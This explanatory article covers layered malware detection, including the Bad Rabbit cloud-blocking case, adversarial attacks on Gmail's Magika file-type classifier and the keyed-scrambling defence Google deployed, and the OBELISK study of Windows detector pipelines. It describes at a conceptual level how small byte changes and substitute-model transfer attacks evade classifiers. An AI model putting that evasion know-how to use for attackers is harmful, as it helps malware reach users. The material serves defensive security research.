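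The slowest stage may finish too late to protect the first users. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a user in St Petersburg who downloaded new ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. A cloud classifier gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware, but the service blocked only files that scored at least 90%, to avoid stopping legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran. Meanwhile, a sandbox ran another copy, and a classifier that used the recorded behaviour scored it at 90.7%. The service began blocking the file 14 minutes after the first download, starting with the tenth user.

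### How an early component can undo the later ones

A stage in the pipeline can block a file, pass it on, release it to the user, or choose which stage sees it next. Adding a stage that can only block files or pass them on never lets more malware through, although it may add false alarms. A stage that can release files or choose their route can let malware bypass every later stage.

Suppose three stages miss 30%, 20% and 50% of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each stage can only block a file or pass it on, 3% of attacks get through all three. If the second stage also releases every file it considers harmless, the third stage never sees the attacks that the second one missed, and 6% get through. If an attacker learns to fool the second stage every time, these rates rise to 15% and 30%.

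### Gmail's file-type classifier

After a fast signature scan, Gmail identifies an attachment's file type and sends the attachment to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or JavaScript programs. These scanners use too much computing power to run on every file. If Gmail misidentifies a malicious PDF, the PDF scanner may never check it.

Magika, a small neural network described by Fratantonio and colleagues, does part of this routing. It reads up to 1,536 bytes of a file. The original version distinguished 113 file types with an average F1 score of 99%. Google reported that Magika let specialised scanners examine 11% more files than the earlier rules had. Its designers did not claim that it could withstand attack.

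Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same ones, so an attacker could study an exact copy of the production model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, which researchers from Google and Google DeepMind published in October 2025, reports that altering 13 bytes of a file misled Magika in 90% of cases before Google deployed a defence. Other checks also influence where Gmail sends a file, so an error by Magika does not always let malware through. The researchers had Gmail's permission, targeted no real users and helped Google deploy the defence.

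They wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool, rather than impossible to fool, so that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

### The defences that Google tried

Each defence gives Gmail a private model that differs from the public one. The researchers assumed an attacker knows the method and can collect similar training data and train substitute models, but does not have the private model's weights or other secrets.

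| Defence | Against one substitute model | Against a better-resourced attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with another random seed | 35% of attacks succeed at 10 bytes | Success approaches that of a direct attack as substitutes increase |
| Another network architecture | The attacker must change more bytes | More varied substitutes raise the success rate |
| Hidden preprocessing | Success falls sharply | Success exceeds 90% with up to 4,096 substitutes |
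| Gradient unpairing | Success falls | Success rises again with substitutes trained the same way |
| One round of keyed scrambling | – | 20% of attacks succeed at 50 bytes with 512 substitutes |

Retraining a model or switching its architecture doesn't change its task or the kind of data it learns from. The old and new models therefore learn similar patterns, and an attack that fools several substitute models at once will often fool the private model too.

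When preprocessing is hidden, the private model reads slightly different parts of the file than an attacker's substitute model does. But so few preprocessing choices are sensible that an attacker can cover many of them with several substitutes. An attacker who first used the classifier's outputs to narrow down the choices needed less computation.

*Gradient unpairing* changes the public model instead of the private one. It continues training the public model with a second term in the loss:

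loss = classification loss + λ × similarity of the two models' gradients

The similarity is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and λ sets its weight. If the gradients differ enough, a change that raises the public model's loss should have little effect on the private one. The method barely reduced accuracy, but an attacker can produce more models the same way and attack them all together.

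### Adversarial training for the file-type classifier

The researchers also trained a private model on a mix of unaltered files and files with a limited number of altered bytes. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% when training included no altered files to 97% with a limit of 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with a limit of 15. The model resisted small changes better, but attacks that altered more bytes than the training limit succeeded almost every time.

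If accuracy on Gmail's traffic fell by two percentage points, as it did in the test, the model would misidentify two billion more files out of every 100 billion. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the test represented all 113 file types equally, while real email contains far more of some types than others.

The experiment may understate what adversarial training can do, because the search attacked the fixed public model instead of the model being trained. The private model therefore learned to handle changes that exploit the public model's weaknesses, but training never searched for the private model's own weaknesses. The sharp failure beyond the training budget also doesn't happen with every model, as Lucas and colleagues' malware classifiers resisted additions well beyond theirs.

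### The defence that Google deployed

Google chose to scramble the input with a secret key. The method borrows from AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. Each full round of AES replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with key material. The defended classifier works as follows:

1. Select the 1,536 bytes that Magika normally reads.
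2. Divide them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. Apply one AES round to each block with the secret key.
4. Give the scrambled bytes to a classifier that has trained on bytes scrambled with the same key.

A substitute model with a different key receives different numbers for the same file, so it learns different patterns. There is therefore no reason to expect a change that misleads the substitute to mislead the private model too. Retraining with a new seed lacks this advantage because both models receive the same bytes.

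The scrambling has to be weak enough for the classifier to learn from the result. In a full AES round, changing one input byte changes four output bytes. After two rounds, it changes all 16, and files that began with similar bytes no longer look alike. The researchers describe the accuracy loss from one round as small, but accuracy fell significantly as they added more. They also scrambled each block separately, because making each block depend on the one before it, as some forms of encryption do, reduced accuracy too much.

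In the test, the attacker trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. Altering 50 bytes then misled the private model 20% of the time. Some of these successes may have been ordinary errors, because random changes to many bytes also confuse the classifier. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

The 50-byte figure isn't directly comparable with the 13-byte one, because the 13-byte figure comes from seven common file formats, while the tests of defences used all 113 types. The attacker also had far fewer substitute models than the 4,096 used against hidden preprocessing. Keyed scrambling clearly did better than the alternatives, but the study does not show how much an attacker would gain from eight times as many substitute models.

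The method may not suit other classifiers. The researchers suspect it works here because file types differ so much that their patterns survive the scrambling. Malicious and harmless programs can differ much more subtly.

### Whether relying on a secret is sound

Keyed defences for image classifiers predate the Gmail study. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed one in which the method is public and only the key is secret. Their threat model excludes attackers who have the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defence that scrambles the contents of small image blocks but leaves each block in place, which helps preserve accuracy. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) reports more than 93%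 clean accuracy with the correct key and limited success for attackers who guessed keys or trained substitute models.

A key does not stop an attacker who learns from the classifier's answers. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) points out that such attacks don't need the key, because the service applies it to every query. The Gmail researchers acknowledge the same limit. Someone with enough queries could search for a file that the private model mislabels, and someone with the key and weights could attack the model directly. Shared query histories, described earlier, may slow an attacker who relies on queries, but not one who has the key and weights.

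Carlini and colleagues' first condition for a defender's secret is that it should be easy to replace, and Gmail's key only partly meets it. Generating a new key is trivial, but the classifier was trained on bytes scrambled with the old one, so Google would have to train a new model. Magika is small enough to make this practical, though not instant. An operator could keep a second model ready, trained with its own key.

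Nobody has shown that it meets their second condition, that attackers cannot extract the secret through queries. One AES round is far too weak for encryption, and standard AES uses at least ten. An attacker who could see the scrambled bytes would have a much better chance of working out the key. Gmail does not reveal them, and a sender may learn only whether a message arrived. But each delivery result still gives an attacker a little information, and the study reports no attempt to recover the key from these results.

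*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes between secrecy as a system's main protection and secrecy as one measure among many. Gmail's key is closer to the second, since the method is public, the service has other defences, and the key removes the advantage attackers had gained from the published model. Using such a key is sound engineering for a classifier that runs on the operator's own servers, especially as it has so little downside. But it doesn't justify removing other checks, and its 20% figure shouldn't be reported as robust accuracy, because the test excluded attackers with full knowledge.

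The same design would be much weaker in a product that runs on customers' computers, because a determined customer could extract both the key and the classifier.

Keeping the production model separate also lets Google continue to publish Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes a public version that recognises more than 200 file types and processes nearly 1,000 files a second on a laptop. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in this public model, but they don't have an exact copy of the one that protects Gmail.

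### A three-stage detector for Windows malware

The Gmail study concerns one component of a private system. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (September 2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a complete pipeline, called OBELISK, from public parts so that they could attack all of it and measure each stage's contribution.

The first stage has 236 malware signatures and a list of 2,648 known Windows files. The second uses boosted decision trees to estimate from a file's structure and contents how likely it is to be malicious. The third runs the file in an emulator and gives the resulting report to a neural network called Nebula.

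In the standard version, the second stage can block a file but not release it, so every harmless program that isn't on the list goes to the emulator. The other versions save time by using two thresholds, δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.037, the second stage releases a file with a 3% probability of being malicious, blocks one with a 97% probability, and sends one with a 50% probability to the emulator.

Some versions also save training time by training later stages only on files that earlier ones did not settle:

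| Version | Can the second stage release files? | Second stage trained on | Third stage trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 reports |
| 1 | Yes | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 reports |
| 2 | Yes | 79,319 files the signatures left unsettled | All 67,611 reports |
| 3 | Yes | 79,319 files the signatures left unsettled | 3,373 to 59,461 reports, depending on δ |

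The researchers tested 37 systems: the first version, plus each of the last three versions at 12 values of δ. They set each system to wrongly flag about 1% of harmless files.

### What filtering saves

The average time per file is:

average time = t₁ + r₂ × t₂ + r₃ × t₃

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times for the three stages, and r₂ and r₃ are the shares of files that reach the second and third. Signatures take a few hundredths of a second, the second stage about 0.26 seconds and emulation about 8.1 seconds. The signatures settle about 13% of files. If half of all files then reach the emulator, as they roughly do in the standard version, the average time per file is about 4.3 seconds. If the second stage settles another 80%, leaving 7% for the emulator, the average falls to about 0.8 seconds. The researchers measured a larger difference. The standard version took at least four seconds, and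 most others took about a tenth of that.

Training also takes less time. Producing 67,611 emulator reports at 8.1 seconds each takes about 152 hours, while producing 3,373 takes less than eight. Version 3 with the largest δ, 0.037, was the fastest to train and still detected about 96% of malware at the 1% false positive rate, so it would have looked like the best choice in an evaluation without attackers.

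### What filtering costs under attack

The researchers started with 700 malicious programs and added harmless content to them using established attack tools. They counted an attack as successful if any of the tools' variants got a given program past the whole system. The attackers had four levels of knowledge, which made a large difference to the signature stage of the standard version:

| What the attacker knows | Attacks stopped by signatures |
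|---|---|
| Nothing about the system's components | about 75% |
| The signatures | about 25% |
| The second-stage model | about 75% |
| The signatures and the second-stage model | about 25% |

The 75% figure is misleadingly high. On ordinary test files, the signatures correctly flagged about 13% of the whole set, or roughly 28% of the malware. They stopped far more of the attacks because the attack tools had inserted content that happened to match a signature. Once attackers avoided such content, the signatures caught about as much malware as they would have without an attack.

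The earlier SLIFER system showed the same effect. Ponte and colleagues attacked its static classifier and ran the files that evaded it through the full chain, which detected 86% of them. Detection fell to 76% without dynamic analysis and to 71% without signatures. The attacker in this test made no attempt to avoid signatures, so the larger drop without them does not show that they are the better defence.

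In the 2026 study, the standard version was the most robust against almost every type of attacker, and version 3 was the least robust. Filtering weakened the system partly by giving attackers a shortcut, because a file that the second stage classified as harmless never reached the emulator. A larger δ makes this shortcut easier to use. At δ = 0.037, the attacker has to lower the estimated probability that a file is malicious to 3.7%, compared with 0.3% at δ = 0.003.

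Second, filtering left less data for training the third stage. With the largest δ, the third stage of version 3 stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two. Even when trained on all the data, it added only a little protection.

Versions 1 and 2 were most robust at a δ of about 0.003 to 0.005. They were less robust at very small values, probably because δ also sets the threshold for blocking. At δ = 0.0001, the second stage blocks a file only if it rates the file at least 99.99% likely to be malicious. It therefore sends many files that it rates almost certainly malicious to the less accurate third stage, which may release them. A designer could avoid this by setting a strict threshold for releasing files and a separate, looser one for blocking them.

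Attacks also slowed the system down, even when they failed. Added content makes a file larger and slower to analyse, and files that pass the first two stages go to the emulator. By the estimate above, an attacker who could get every file to the emulator would raise the average time from about 0.8 to 8.4 seconds.

### Comparing the results and choosing a version

An earlier study by the same group, *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the finding about training data. It reported better robustness when classifiers were trained only on files that signatures left undecided. But it compared a system that had signatures with classifiers that had none, so the signatures may account for the improvement. Every version in the 2026 study had signatures, so that study is a better test of the effect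 of reducing the training data.

The 2025 study also shows how an early stage can limit a chain's accuracy. Its 2,700 signatures wrongly flagged between 0.9% and 1% of harmless files, and adjusting the later classifier could not correct those errors. For the 2026 study, the researchers discarded every signature that had raised a false alarm on the training data. False alarms from signatures became negligible, while the share of malware the signatures caught fell only from 34% to roughly 28% on largely the same test malware.

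Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version where accuracy and robustness matter most and users can wait several seconds. They recommend version 1 with δ at about 0.003 where long training is acceptable but answers must be fast. As a compromise when no single constraint dominates, they recommend version 3 with the same δ. They suggest version 3 with δ at 0.037 only when computation is scarce in both training and use.

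These results probably overstate robustness. No attack targeted the third stage directly or used the complete system's outputs to improve its files. The malware dates from early 2022, and the researchers did not separately measure the effect of packing. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any single detection rate, because all versions faced the same kinds of attack.

### Rules for placing components

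A designer can start by listing the components that can release a file or choose where it goes next. These components need the strongest protection and the most demanding tests, even if their task is as ordinary as identifying file types. Gmail used one such component to choose which malware scanner checked each file, although its designers had never claimed it was robust.

Checks that apply to every file should run before the service routes files to scanners by type. A detector inside the PDF scanner cannot catch a malicious PDF that the service sent elsewhere. If two file-type checks disagree, or one is uncertain, the service can run the scanners for both types. This requires extra computation only for those files.

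The threshold for releasing a file should be stricter than the one for passing it on, and the owner should set it using attacks as well as ordinary traffic. The owner can also audit released files at random. Sending 1% of them to an 8.1-second emulator would add about 0.08 seconds to the average time per file. If an attacker got 500 malicious files past the second stage, there would be a 99% chance that at least one reached the emulator. The audit helps only if the emulator's classifier can recognise the attack, so that classifier needs training on a broad range of files.

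The owner also has to decide how to classify files when a component fails to analyse them. SLIFER's dynamic stage could not analyse 39–45% of files in the two test sets. On the more recent set, the full system had 89% detection and 6.4% false positives when it treated files that failed analysis as harmless. Treating them as malicious raised detection to 96% but false positives to 26%. Ponte and colleagues therefore recommend treating these files as harmless, but half of the attacks that evaded SLIFER succeeded because the analysis failed. Where a delay is acceptable, a service can hold these files and try another analysis tool.

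Holding files is also the only way a slow stage can protect the first recipient. An email service can often delay a suspicious attachment for several minutes. Software that checks a program when a user opens it usually has to decide sooner, so it needs a lower blocking threshold or a way to undo damage after a late verdict.

Secrets are most useful in components that run on the operator's servers. The tester should measure how well the chain detects malware with every secret intact, then repeat the test after giving the attacker the signatures, the early models and any keys. If detection falls sharply in the second test, the owner needs to know how quickly the team can replace the leaked secrets and which later stage would catch the malware in the meantime.
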